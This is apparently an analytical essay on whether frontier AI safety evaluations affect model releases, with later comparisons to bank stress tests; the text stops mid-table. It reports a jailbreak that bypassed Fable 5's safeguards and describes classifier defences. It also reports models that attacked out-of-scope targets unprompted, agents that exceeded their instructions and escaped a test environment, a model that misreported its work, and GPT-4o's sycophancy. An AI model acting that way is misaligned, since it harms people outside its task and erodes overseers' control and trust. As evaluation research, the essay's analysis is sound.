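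Gemini 4 Argon is harder to classify. 9to5Google's *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model* (September 2026) reported that Google restricted access at first, and Freedom Bunker counts four Gemini 4 frontier models released between mid-October and 18 November. A company may restrict access because of a worrying test result, but it may also be short of computing power or want a few large customers to try the product first, so the restriction alone does not count as a fail.

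### Mythos Preview and Fable 5

Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public because of its capabilities. In April 2026 it announced that the model had uncovered thousands of software vulnerabilities. Because this skill could help attackers as well as defenders, Anthropic offered the model only to selected companies, through a defensive security programme called Project Glasswing. According to Mint's *Anthropic ‘abruptly’ disables Fable 5, Mythos 5*, the company did not intend at that point to make Mythos Preview generally available. By June, about 200 organisations had access, including the US government, according to NDTV Profit's *Explained* (2026).

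Restricting access is a safeguard that can fail. Tech Trenches reports that an unauthorised group reached Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it. According to the same newsletter, Amodei wrote on X in October that Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding Mythos back from February to June. He has an interest in making the loss sound large, but the estimate is plausible with rivals so close behind.

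On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a successor. It released Claude Fable 5 to the public with filters on cybersecurity and other high-risk subjects, and gave Glasswing members Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some of those safeguards lifted. Anthropic wrote in the models' system card that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, though it judged the model below its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. For cyberattacks, the case for releasing Fable 5 to the public therefore depended on the filters.

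According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total before launch looking for jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. None of them found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of the model's cyber abilities.

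Anthropic expected that somebody would eventually find a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, and it did not claim that the model would resist all narrow jailbreaks, which work only in specific circumstances. It aimed to make broad jailbreaks very hard to develop and to catch people who used jailbreaks of any kind. It keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days for this purpose, a rule that it admits has lost it some goodwill. Fable 5 passed by this standard, which allowed for some successful attacks.

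### The directive of 12 June

Three days after the launch, Anthropic received an order to cut off both models from all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those on its own staff. ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models* explains that Anthropic disabled the models for everyone because it had no way to check its users' nationality. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the order came from the Commerce Department, and describes it as the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model. Export control law gave the government a way to undo a release that it had no power to refuse under the federal executive order on AI testing.

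The government's order cited national security without giving details, and most of what the public knows about the reason comes from Anthropic, the company it acted against. Anthropic understood the concern to be a jailbreak of Fable 5, and later confirmed that researchers at Amazon, whose cloud service sells access to Anthropic's models, had reported one. With its safeguards bypassed, the model found several software vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code to exploit a flaw, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*.

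Anthropic objected that the jailbreak was narrow, the flaws were minor, and other public models could find them without any jailbreak. It later said that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 had all found the same flaws, and that every model tested could reproduce the exploit, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic also argued that government recalls over findings like this one "would essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry (quoted in Davison, 2026, *Anthropic responds to Fable 5, Mythos 5 suspension*).

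The comparison with other models is a good reply to the claim that the jailbreak had given anyone a new weapon. It does less to answer the worry that the jailbreak might have given one to someone else. Amazon's researchers demonstrated what they had asked for, and an attacker using the same method could have asked for something harder. Anthropic also maintained that the technique exposed no abilities unique to its Mythos-class models. To support that, testers would have to try the jailbreak on requests well beyond those in the original demonstration.

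Anthropic and the government seem to have disagreed more about what counted as passing than about the result. Anthropic had expected narrow jailbreaks and set up monitoring to deal with them, whereas the government treated one such jailbreak as enough reason to stop foreign access. They had not agreed in advance on a rule that would settle which of them was right.

Anthropic also complained that it had received only verbal evidence, and it wanted any government power to block a release to follow a process set by statute. In October it was promoting a draft bill in Congress that would have made blocking a release very difficult. According to Tech Trenches' description of the leaked text, only the Commerce Department could request a halt, and a federal judge would have to agree. The release would also have to pose an imminent risk of more than $1bn in damage or of more than 50 people being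 killed or seriously injured. If Anthropic described the evidence accurately, the June order would almost certainly have failed that test.

### How Fable 5 came back

On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for a group of US organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Lacsina notes in *Claude Fable 5 is back after US ban. Here's what changed* that the underlying model had not fundamentally changed. Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a small AI system that monitors conversations and blocks harmful requests. When it blocks one, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead.

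Anthropic says the classifier stops the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, evaluated the new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, called them "extraordinarily strong" (Infosecurity Magazine, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*).

The classifier also rejects more harmless programming requests than the old one did, and users had already complained that Fable 5 was too restrictive. Such errors are hard to avoid when dangerous requests are rare. As a hypothetical example, if 100 of every million requests were dangerous, a filter that stopped 99% of them and wrongly blocked 2% of the others would block 99 dangerous requests and 19,998 harmless ones, or about 200 harmless requests for each dangerous one. A developer can often pass a stricter safeguard evaluation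 by tolerating more of these errors, and much of the inconvenience falls on its customers.

### GPT-6 Astra at the Critical level

In September, OpenAI also split a model into public and restricted versions, after a more serious finding about its capabilities. Reuters reported in August, in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*, that OpenAI could not rule out that the unreleased GPT-6 Astra had reached the company's Critical level for cyberattacks. OpenAI had paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet strengthened controls. On 1 September it classified Astra as its first model at that level, and two days later it began the release.

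OpenAI's framework permits this if the company judges its safeguards sufficient. According to the launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI released the model first to a limited set of organisations and planned to give paying ChatGPT users and software developers access "over the coming days". The general version refuses advanced cyber requests. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber abilities. OpenAI planned to widen that access through a programme called Daybreak.

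The "Critical" finding determined which abilities each group of users would get, rather than whether the model would be released. Whether that was prudent depends on how hard the model's refusals are to bypass, and the case of Fable 5 in June had shown that somebody may bypass them soon after a launch.

Later in September, a test by the UK's AI Security Institute raised a separate concern. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* reported that the institute had examined a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. In 29.2% of runs in a simulated environment, the model attacked targets outside its assignment through software those targets relied on, without being asked to. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs.

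The filters were off, so these figures do not describe the product the public uses. They are more relevant to what could happen if someone stole the weights, or if the filters missed an attack the model had started by itself. The institute reported them on 28 September, 25 days after the release began, so customers who signed up in the first weeks could not consider them.

### Why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra

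On the same day, OpenAI announced that it was holding back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization" and also fell short in how it reported its work to users.

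Jain described a trade-off between obeying limits and being persistent. If a user asks an AI agent to update a file that it lacks permission to change, a lazy agent gives up at once, while an overly persistent one might search for somebody's password. According to Jain, GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models, but OpenAI was not satisfied with how well it obeyed limits.

The fault was in how the model went about its tasks, which is harder to fix from outside the model than a dangerous ability in one field. OpenAI can set a filter to block requests for cyberattacks, but a filter for overstepping would have to detect, in any kind of work, when an agent does something its user did not allow.

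The timing of the delay allows more than one explanation. Beaumont notes in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* that OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models the week before, after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions and accessed government websites. The announcement also came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. GPT-6.1 Astra may have behaved worse than GPT-6 Astra. If it didn't, OpenAI may have tightened its standards after the summer's problems, or wanted to appear responsible to officials in Washington. Scores for both models on the same test would settle much of this, but Jain's quoted remarks include none.

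### Anthropic's three delays of November

In his essay of 30 November, Amodei described three separate measures, and several press accounts ran them together.

Anthropic postponed pre-training, the first stage of training, for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models that were further along until it could improve its misuse classifiers. It had delayed full internal use of one frontier model as well, limiting what employees could do with it while testing continued and the company strengthened its monitoring and controls.

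Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei on the paused releases and the internal limits, but his opening combines these with the six-week postponement into a single delay. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, similarly describes the postponed training as a pause in release, though a model whose pre-training has not begun could not have been ready for release. A CNN report carried by Scripps News distinguishes the postponed training from the paused releases.

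The paused releases are the clearest case of a developer acting on an evaluation. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had found one of its safeguards, its classifiers, "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". The limits on internal use may also have followed a bad test result, but Amodei's wording could also mean that staff simply wanted more time.

How much Anthropic gave up is unclear because Amodei did not name the affected models in that passage. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, so either the pause began after those launches or it does not cover them.

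No test result could have caused the delay in pre-training, because there was no model to test. Amodei said that no safety or security incident had caused it either. Nolan reports that rumours of an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption had circulated the weekend before, but the company has not confirmed them and some experts thought them overblown.

Anthropic is using the time to make the weights harder to steal and to improve alignment, meaning how closely a model's behaviour matches what people intend. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and is now moving more than 100 others. Mathur adds that Anthropic has set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. These steps are close to METR's advice to secure the weights before building anything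 stronger. Amodei will extend the delay if he is not satisfied by January, but he presents all these measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement, as Nolan reports, and closed 15.9% higher, according to an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. If investors reliably rewarded delays, a developer would have less reason to want lenient results. But one day's trading is weak evidence that they do, especially since the index provider MSCI was adding the stock to its indexes at that day's close, which forces some funds to buy regardless of the news.

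### Does passing lead to wider release?

Nearly every model released to the public has passed some evaluation, so a list of released models with favourable results does not show that the results affected which models were released. For example, three hypothetical companies have each released 20 models with a favourable report on every one. Company A tested 20 models, and all passed. Company B tested 30 and abandoned the 10 that failed. Company C tested 20, found that 10 failed, and adjusted the tests until those 10 passed. All three companies have the same published record, although only Company B's tests kept any models from the public.

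To tell these companies apart, an outsider would need to know what happened after a model failed an evaluation. OpenAI and Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT agent, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-6 Astra had reached a capability threshold, or treated them as though they had, and released all four with added safeguards. Mythos Preview was released only to selected organisations, but a successor built on the same groundwork was released to the public two months later with filters.

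Shortcomings in safeguards or conduct had harsher consequences. Fable 5 was unavailable for more than two weeks, OpenAI kept GPT-6.1 Astra internal, and Anthropic paused its general releases. One likely reason is that when a model is too capable in one field, its developer can filter requests in that field and still sell the model for other uses, but this doesn't help if the filter itself has failed.

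Commercial incentives probably have the same effect. Dangerous abilities tend to come with useful ones, since a model that finds security flaws is also good at programming, so customers often badly want a model that crosses a capability threshold. They have less use for an agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work. OpenAI may therefore have lost less by holding back GPT-6.1 Astra than it would have by holding back GPT-6 Astra. All this rests on a few prominent cases, and one more major failed evaluation could change the conclusion.

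Expansions of access are more informative than launches because they show a developer changing its mind about who may use a kind of model. The move from Mythos Preview to Fable 5 best supports the claim that passing a safeguard evaluation allows wider release. Anthropic did not plan to release Mythos Preview to the public. It then developed new safeguards, had outsiders attack them for weeks, and publicly released Fable 5, a model of the same class, while keeping the version with fewer safeguards restricted.

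Competition could have produced the same sequence. If Anthropic was losing part of its lead with each month of waiting, the pressure to release grew whether or not the safeguards improved, and the tests may have affected only how Anthropic released a model it would have released anyway. The restriction on Mythos 5 is evidence against the simplest version of this explanation, since Anthropic could have sold that model widely too.

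GPT-6 Astra's move from selected organisations to paying users is weaker evidence. OpenAI announced the wider release at launch and expected it within days, so the first users' experience had little time to affect the decision, except by revealing an unexpected problem bad enough to stop the release.

The return of Fable 5 comes closest to an experiment, because the underlying model stayed the same while the filter and the access changed. But the terms between Anthropic and the government changed too, so either the test or the new terms could have led to access being restored. According to The Decoder, Anthropic promised to give access before release to models that advance security-sensitive abilities, promptly share jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. In a letter to the company that ITPro quotes from the BBC, Commerce Secretary Howard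 Lutnick referred to Anthropic's agreement to "proactively detect and address security risks". He also said publicly that officials had worked with Anthropic to analyse and approve Fable 5.

The treatment of Mythos 5 makes the bargain look more important. The government let selected US organisations use the model again four days before it lifted the controls on Fable 5, although Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. It evidently gave more weight to who those organisations were than to how well the filters performed.

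Poor results for a safeguard or for a model's conduct can delay or narrow a release. If the companies' accounts are accurate, GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic's paused releases are evidence against thezvi's suspicion that pre-release tests may have no power to constrain developers. It is much less certain that passing causes wider release. Mythos is the one good example, and even there the company had other reasons to go ahead, with rivals close behind.

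### What the public record leaves out

The number of publicly known failures is a minimum. *The Wall Street Journal* was the first to report that OpenAI would hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, and OpenAI published its statement the same day. Anthropic held back Mythos for months, but Amodei gave his account of this only in October, long after Fable 5 had gone on sale. A developer that drops a model before outsiders have heard of it publishes no system card. There may be many such models, in which case tests stop more models than the table suggests, or the few known holds may be nearly all there have ever been.

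Developers also choose which results to publish. When METR worked inside Anthropic from August to October 2026, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to Tech Trenches. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed account of what a model can do for attackers may help them. The Federal Reserve, by contrast, publishes a result for every bank in its annual test, including those that do badly.

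Published results also do not show the conditions in which testers worked. A favourable report looks the same whether they had three months or a week. In 2024, some OpenAI employees complained that testers had only a week for GPT-4o.

The biggest unknown is what developers would have done without the tests. Anthropic's staff would surely have noticed that Mythos Preview was finding thousands of vulnerabilities, and might have restricted it without a formal evaluation. OpenAI had already seen its agents break out of a test environment in the summer and breach another company, Hugging Face, which was reason enough to be wary of a more persistent model. Testing is more likely to have led to the precautionary safeguards on Claude Opus 4, because nobody had caught the model helping to build a weapon, and the doubt about whether it could came largely from the evaluations.

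Outsiders could judge this more easily if developers announced before testing which results would stop a launch. The Federal Reserve's formula does something similar for banks' payouts. Jain wrote of a "bar" and Amodei of a "standard" when they explained why their companies had held models back, but neither gave a number.

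## Accounts of pressure from inside companies and testing bodies

Developers rarely announce a pass mark in advance, so outsiders depend heavily on employees and testers to learn how release conditions work in practice. These people have described four kinds of pressure. Testers may have too little time, or their employer may lose money if they find a problem. They may lack access to the right version of a model or permission to publish their findings. Those who see a problem may lack the authority to stop a release. Many of these people spoke anonymously, so it matters what each was in a position to know.

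### One week for GPT-4o

In July 2024, *The Washington Post* reported that OpenAI had rushed the safety tests of GPT-4o, which it launched that May. GPT-4o was OpenAI's first big chance to apply its new Preparedness Framework. According to three anonymous people familiar with the matter, some members of the safety team felt pressured to hurry the tests for catastrophic risks to meet the launch date set by the company's leaders. OpenAI invited staff to a launch party before the testing began, and the testers finished in one week despite complaints from employees.

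One of the three said "we basically failed at the process", which suggests this person was close to it. Two former employees criticised OpenAI under their own names but were less well placed to judge these tests. William Saunders, a research engineer, described a pattern of rushed safety work, but he had resigned in February. Jan Leike, who had co-led a team working on the dangers of far more advanced AI, resigned days after the launch. He was criticising the company as a whole when he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

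OpenAI's spokesperson said the company "didn't cut corners" but had found the launch stressful, and promised more time in future. A representative of the team responsible for the tests, also speaking anonymously, said a week was enough to complete them, though he agreed that the timing had been "squeezed" and that OpenAI should not work this way again. His team had rehearsed the tests and had scheduled human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It had also warned the Safety Advisory Group to expect little time to review the results.

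The representative had agreed on a fallback plan with the company's leaders in April. If the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. This made a failing result less disruptive, because testers could report a problem without cancelling the launch. The public backstop had a similar effect on the American bank stress tests of 2009. But under this plan, the tests were expected to decide which version OpenAI launched in May, not whether it launched one.

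The critics and OpenAI agree that the tests took a week but disagree about whether that was long enough. None of the people quoted pointed to a dangerous ability that the testers had missed. Many employees had expected GPT-4o to pass but were dismayed that OpenAI treated its own protocol as an afterthought.

### From six months to a few days

Nine months later, the *Financial Times* reported that testing times at OpenAI had become shorter still. The article, reproduced in Goldbach's *Need Longer AI Testing Time* (2025), drew on eight people familiar with the company's testing. Staff and outside groups had recently had only days to evaluate new models. Some had less than a week for o3, a model designed for complex reasoning that OpenAI hoped to release as early as the following week. Testers had six months for GPT-4, which came out in 2023. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing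 as it races to innovate* (2025) and City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* repeated the finding, but both relied on the *Financial Times*, so they are not independent confirmation.

A person who tested GPT-4 said that testers discovered some of its dangerous capabilities only after two months of work. Finding them within a week would have required working about nine times as fast. OpenAI replied that testers could now work faster because it had automated some of the tests. Whether this answers the criticism depends on how the GPT-4 testers found those capabilities. A computer can run a fixed set of tasks overnight, but if the testers came across the capabilities while exploring, nobody could have written the tasks beforehand.

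OpenAI had committed to testing customised versions of its models. For such a test, staff train a copy on specialised material, such as virology data, to see how much help a determined attacker could get from it. This is expensive because the company has to hire experts, build data sets and set aside engineers and computing power. According to the same *Financial Times* article, OpenAI had run these tests only in a limited way, with an older and less capable model. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, said that without them AI companies could be underestimating the worst risks.

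OpenAI answered that there was no agreed recipe for such training and that it was open about its methods in its reports. Outsiders can check this part of the testimony by seeing whether a published report gives a score for the newer model. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that the safety report for one newer model, o3-mini, gave a result after such training only for GPT-4o.

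The article also said that OpenAI ran safety tests on checkpoints, versions of a model that it improves further before release. A former member of its technical staff called it bad practice to release a different model from the one tested. OpenAI said the checkpoints were "basically identical" to the models it launched. Neither side gave scores for both a checkpoint and the finished model on the same test, which would show how much the difference mattered.

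### The update that users liked

Two weeks after the *Financial Times* story, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o and withdrew it within days. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI's own review, reports that the updated model was sycophantic and that it flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

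OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals that reward a model during training. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The company had four kinds of check before the launch.

| Check | What OpenAI looked for | What it found |
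|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Skill at maths, programming and chat; personality; general usefulness | Generally good results |
| Hands-on testing by experienced staff | Whether the model behaved as intended in conversation | Some testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users; also answers about suicide and health | No test covered sycophancy |
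| Trial with a small number of users | Ratings, preferences and patterns of use | Users seemed to like the update |

OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems, but none of this work was part of the launch process. The hands-on testers did not identify sycophancy as the problem, and some were more worried about a change in tone and style. The people deciding on the launch therefore had to weigh good results against a vague unease, and they went ahead because of the positive signals from trial users. OpenAI later called this decision "the wrong call". The software developer and blogger Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was putting the automated tests and the user trial ahead of the experts' judgement.

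The user trial was a particularly poor check on this fault. OpenAI had used users' approval to help train the model, then used it again to decide whether the model was ready. A model that has learned to please people will probably do well in a trial that measures whether they are pleased. The expert testers instead judged the model against the company's written principles for how its models should behave, but they lacked the authority to delay the launch on a hunch.

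OpenAI began sending out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company knew the model was misbehaving, and late that night staff changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday OpenAI started to restore the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI could do this because the model runs on computers it controls.

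OpenAI then changed its launch process. It said it would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even if its only evidence was indirect measurements or testers' impressions and the user trial looked good. It promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and, in some cases, have volunteers try a model before its launch. It also said it would announce even small updates and list their known limitations.

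Under the new rule, the testers' unease could have stopped the April update. Managers still decide how many testers must object, and how strongly, to stop a release. In September 2026, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of the model's conduct, a decision consistent with the change.

A company reviewing its own mistake has reasons to play it down, and OpenAI does not report how many experts had doubts or whether anyone wanted to meet a launch date. But its main admission, that it launched despite a warning, is embarrassing enough to be credible.

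### What employees said in November 2026

By November 2026, some insiders doubted that any amount of testing would make the next models fit for release. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cited more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies, who said that many employees no longer believed the most powerful internal models could be released safely. Some insiders thought researchers would solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

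The sources also described financial pressure. Researchers and employees with direct knowledge of what releasing the models would mean feared that executives would choose profit over safety, and several thought that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, had already made a similar charge publicly when he resigned in September, writing that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026).

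Employees can know how a model behaved in internal tests and what their colleagues think of it. They are less likely to know what an executive will decide next month, so their fear about profits is a prediction. Two dozen people also cannot show how common a view is among thousands of employees, and some of Mills's interviewees worked outside the companies. However, employees who own shares have a financial reason to keep quiet about doubts that could delay a product, which makes their accounts more credible when they do voice such doubts.

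OpenAI's spokesperson answered that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that it might hold back "even when it costs us" and pointed to its delay in training a recent model. The spokesperson also objected to keeping the strongest models inside the companies, an idea some insiders favoured. This objection resembled METR's point that a model can do harm before its release.

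Amodei announced Anthropic's pause on general releases six days after Mills's story, and said the company's setbacks had caused "costly delays", according to Scripps News. The pause is one decision that seems to have turned out better than the employees predicted. It may have come about partly because employees had argued for it, in which case their fears were useful.

### Anthropic and its shareholders

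Anthropic had just become a public company. It raised a record $81.3bn by selling shares on the stock market and another $26bn privately, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Its market value was $1.75 trillion after the first day of trading, on 19 November, but fell by about a quarter, to around $1.3 trillion, by the end of the month.

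Legal experts told NPR that the demands of being a public company may cloud safety decisions that could hurt the share price, such as whether to delay a risky model. Employees, probably including those who test the models, also have a personal stake in the share price. NPR puts the combined holdings of Anthropic's 5,300 employees at an estimated $232bn, an average of nearly $44m each. If that total includes the seven co-founders, who have more than $20bn apiece, everyone else averages at most about $17m. A 10% fall in the share price would cost the average employee between $1.7m and $4.4m on paper, or less if the founders' stakes are much larger than $20bn each.

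Anthropic has some protection against such pressure. It is a public benefit corporation, so its board must balance shareholders' interests with its social mission, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can appoint four of the seven directors. However, the seven co-founders can dissolve the Trust if they agree unanimously and have the support of a majority of voting shareholders. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School imagines a dispute over whether to delay a model by a couple of months for extra tests, in which the founders and employees could join forces to neutralise the Trust's control. The unanimity requirement makes this harder, because a single founder who sided with the Trust could block the dissolution.

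Amodei called the conflict between safety and progress one of the "central tensions at the heart of the company". At the opening of trading, he promised to take as long as necessary to be confident in Anthropic's models. But the company may be hearing less from critics who would hold him to that promise. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes an acrimonious split between Anthropic and the AI safety movement that helped create it.

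### The government's own testers

A government tester does not lose sales when a model fails, but it depends on politicians for its director, its budget and permission to publish. The Commerce Department's testing body, CAISI, has had trouble with all three. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes this partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic, where Burns used to work. His successor, Chris Fall, started the same month and resigned in July, according to Axios' *Trump AI security agency head resigns* (2026). The head of the centre's parent institute has filled in since then. The centre still had no permanent leader in November, when Associated Press published *Staff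 at the US center for AI safety*.

The centre gets $10m a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart. OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars preparing human evaluators for GPT-4o alone. If each such exercise cost $500,000, twenty would use up the centre's annual budget.

Officials told the centre in June to pause public reports on the models it reviewed while the government carried out its new executive order on testing, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cites *The Wall Street Journal*. On 30 June, Senator Budd's office (2026) released his letter asking the White House to let the centre publish where possible. The centre had not resumed publishing by November. As a result, the public knows of its praise for the new safeguards on Fable 5 only through Anthropic, which made them.

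The government has also kept its voluntary testing framework private. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for documents about the framework and reached an agreement with the government in September. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration still declined to produce key documents in November.

Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The officials knew of the conversations and spoke anonymously to protect people who still work there. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. Critics of the arrangement worry that officials might alter or tone down the centre's findings in deference to the technology industry. Others argue that being closer to President Trump could give the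 centre more prominence, and perhaps more money.

The hopeful view has some merit. Testers have little effect if nobody with power reads their results, and the order against Fable 5 in June showed how quickly a worried administration can undo a release. A centre that has the president's attention might also get a budget closer to Britain's. But an administration with the power to act on a finding can also suppress it, to help a company it likes or to avoid an awkward question about a company it has just approved.

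Publishing the centre's findings would reduce this danger without cutting the centre off from the White House. Officials could still overrule the testers, but everyone would know that they had. Some findings about cyberattacks and weapons would have to stay secret, though the centre could often publish a short verdict without the details. The Associated Press's sources did not claim that the White House had changed any finding, but as long as the centre publishes nothing, outsiders cannot tell if the White House does so.

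### From pressure to a changed result

Showing that pressure changed a result requires knowing what the result would have been without it. The table gives an example of each kind of pressure and the type of evidence needed to show its effect.

| Pressure | Example | Evidence of a changed result |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Some o3 testers had less than a week | A longer test of the same model finds a danger that the short one missed |
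| Money | Anthropic's employees own its shares | People with no stake read the same data and reach a harsher verdict |
| Access | OpenAI gave specialised training only to an older model | The newer model scores as more dangerous after the same training |
| Authority | Expert testers had doubts about the GPT-4o update | Records show that a manager overruled a warning that proved correct |

The GPT-4o update is the only case with evidence of this kind, because OpenAI admitted that it had been warned and the testers turned out to be right. Even in that case, nobody altered a test result. The automated tests and the user trial worked as designed, but the people deciding on the launch wrongly trusted them over the testers' warning.

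Complaints are weak evidence of a bad result when people would complain about a good one as well. Suppose, with invented figures, that pressure spoils 20 of every 100 tests. Employees complain to a reporter after 16 of the spoiled tests and after 48 of the 80 sound ones, since a rushed week is unpleasant whether or not the testers miss anything. A reader who hears a complaint should then put the chance that the test was spoiled at

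16 ÷ (16 + 48) = 25%,

which is barely more than the 20% to begin with. If employees complained after only 8 of the sound tests, the chance would be 67%. Nobody knows which of these is closer to the truth at OpenAI or Anthropic, because reporters hear mainly from people who are unhappy. Researchers have measured the effects of deadlines and of who pays the tester in other fields, where they can compare many decisions made under different conditions.

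Employees' silence is also hard to interpret, because someone bound by a confidentiality agreement may say nothing about a test that went badly wrong. In June 2024, several current and former OpenAI employees signed an open letter asking AI companies to release their workers from such agreements so that they could warn regulators and the public. The three people who spoke to *The Washington Post* the following month did so anonymously because they feared retaliation.

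## What happened when supervisors tested banks and mortgage companies

Outsiders can seldom tell whether an AI evaluation's result was correct. They can sometimes tell with a financial stress test, because a later crash may show which institutions were sound. An American regulator kept passing two mortgage companies until the government had to take them over. In 2009, other American supervisors publicly reported that ten large banks were short of capital, and helped to calm a panic. European supervisors passed several banks that needed rescuing within months, and ran a stricter review in 2014.

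### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy home loans from American lenders and guarantee payments to the investors who fund them. In June 2008 they held or guaranteed about $5.2 trillion of mortgages. In 1992 Congress created a regulator for them, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), and told it to base a capital requirement on a stress test. OFHEO took almost ten years to build the test. When it took effect in 2002, economists including Joseph Stiglitz concluded that a company meeting the standard had an "effectively zero" risk of insolvency.

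Both companies reported more capital than the test required in all 24 quarters it was in force. In early 2008, with house prices already falling, the test still indicated that they could survive ten bad years. On 6 September the government took control of both, and the Treasury eventually put $187.5bn into them. *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (Frame, Gerardi and Willen, 2015) reconstructs the part of the test that covered 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, about three quarters of the companies' business, to find out what had gone wrong.

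The reported record makes Fannie Mae look slightly better than it was. OFHEO later forced it to correct its accounts, and on the corrected figures it fell short of a separate legal minimum in 2002 and 2003 and barely met the stress-test requirement in 2003.

To pass, a company needed enough capital to stay above zero through a ten-year slump, plus another 30% to cover management and operational failures. The law fixed the interest-rate shocks. OFHEO had to base loan losses on the worst regional experience on record, and it chose mortgages made in Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi and Oklahoma in 1983 and 1984. It assumed that house prices everywhere would follow the path they took in the West South Central states from 1984 to 1993. A statistical model then predicted how many borrowers would default, using factors such as a loan's age and its size relative to the value of the house.

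OFHEO fitted this model to loans made between 1979 and 1997 and never refitted it, although lending changed a great deal afterwards. In data from before 2000, someone who had borrowed more than 90% of a home's value was about four times as likely to default as someone who had borrowed less than 60%. In data from 2001 to 2008, the ratio was 16. Frame and colleagues fed the old model the actual path of house prices and interest rates, so any errors would come from the model. It predicted that about 0.5% of loans would default within two years, but the true rate was about 2.0% at the end of 2007 and 2.5% in 2008. Refitting the model every quarter to the latest seven years of data cut the errors by about half once the housing bust began.

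The scenario was also too mild. OFHEO assumed house prices would fall 11% from peak to trough, but they fell almost 18%. It also assumed prices would rise 2% over the first ten quarters, when new loans become more likely to default.

The table separates the two faults. The law required the companies to hold capital equal to at least 0.45% of the loans they guaranteed, and the table shows the quarter in which projected losses would first have exceeded that minimum.

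| Default model | House prices assumed | Losses exceed the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| OFHEO's original | OFHEO's scenario (11% fall) | Third quarter of 2008 |
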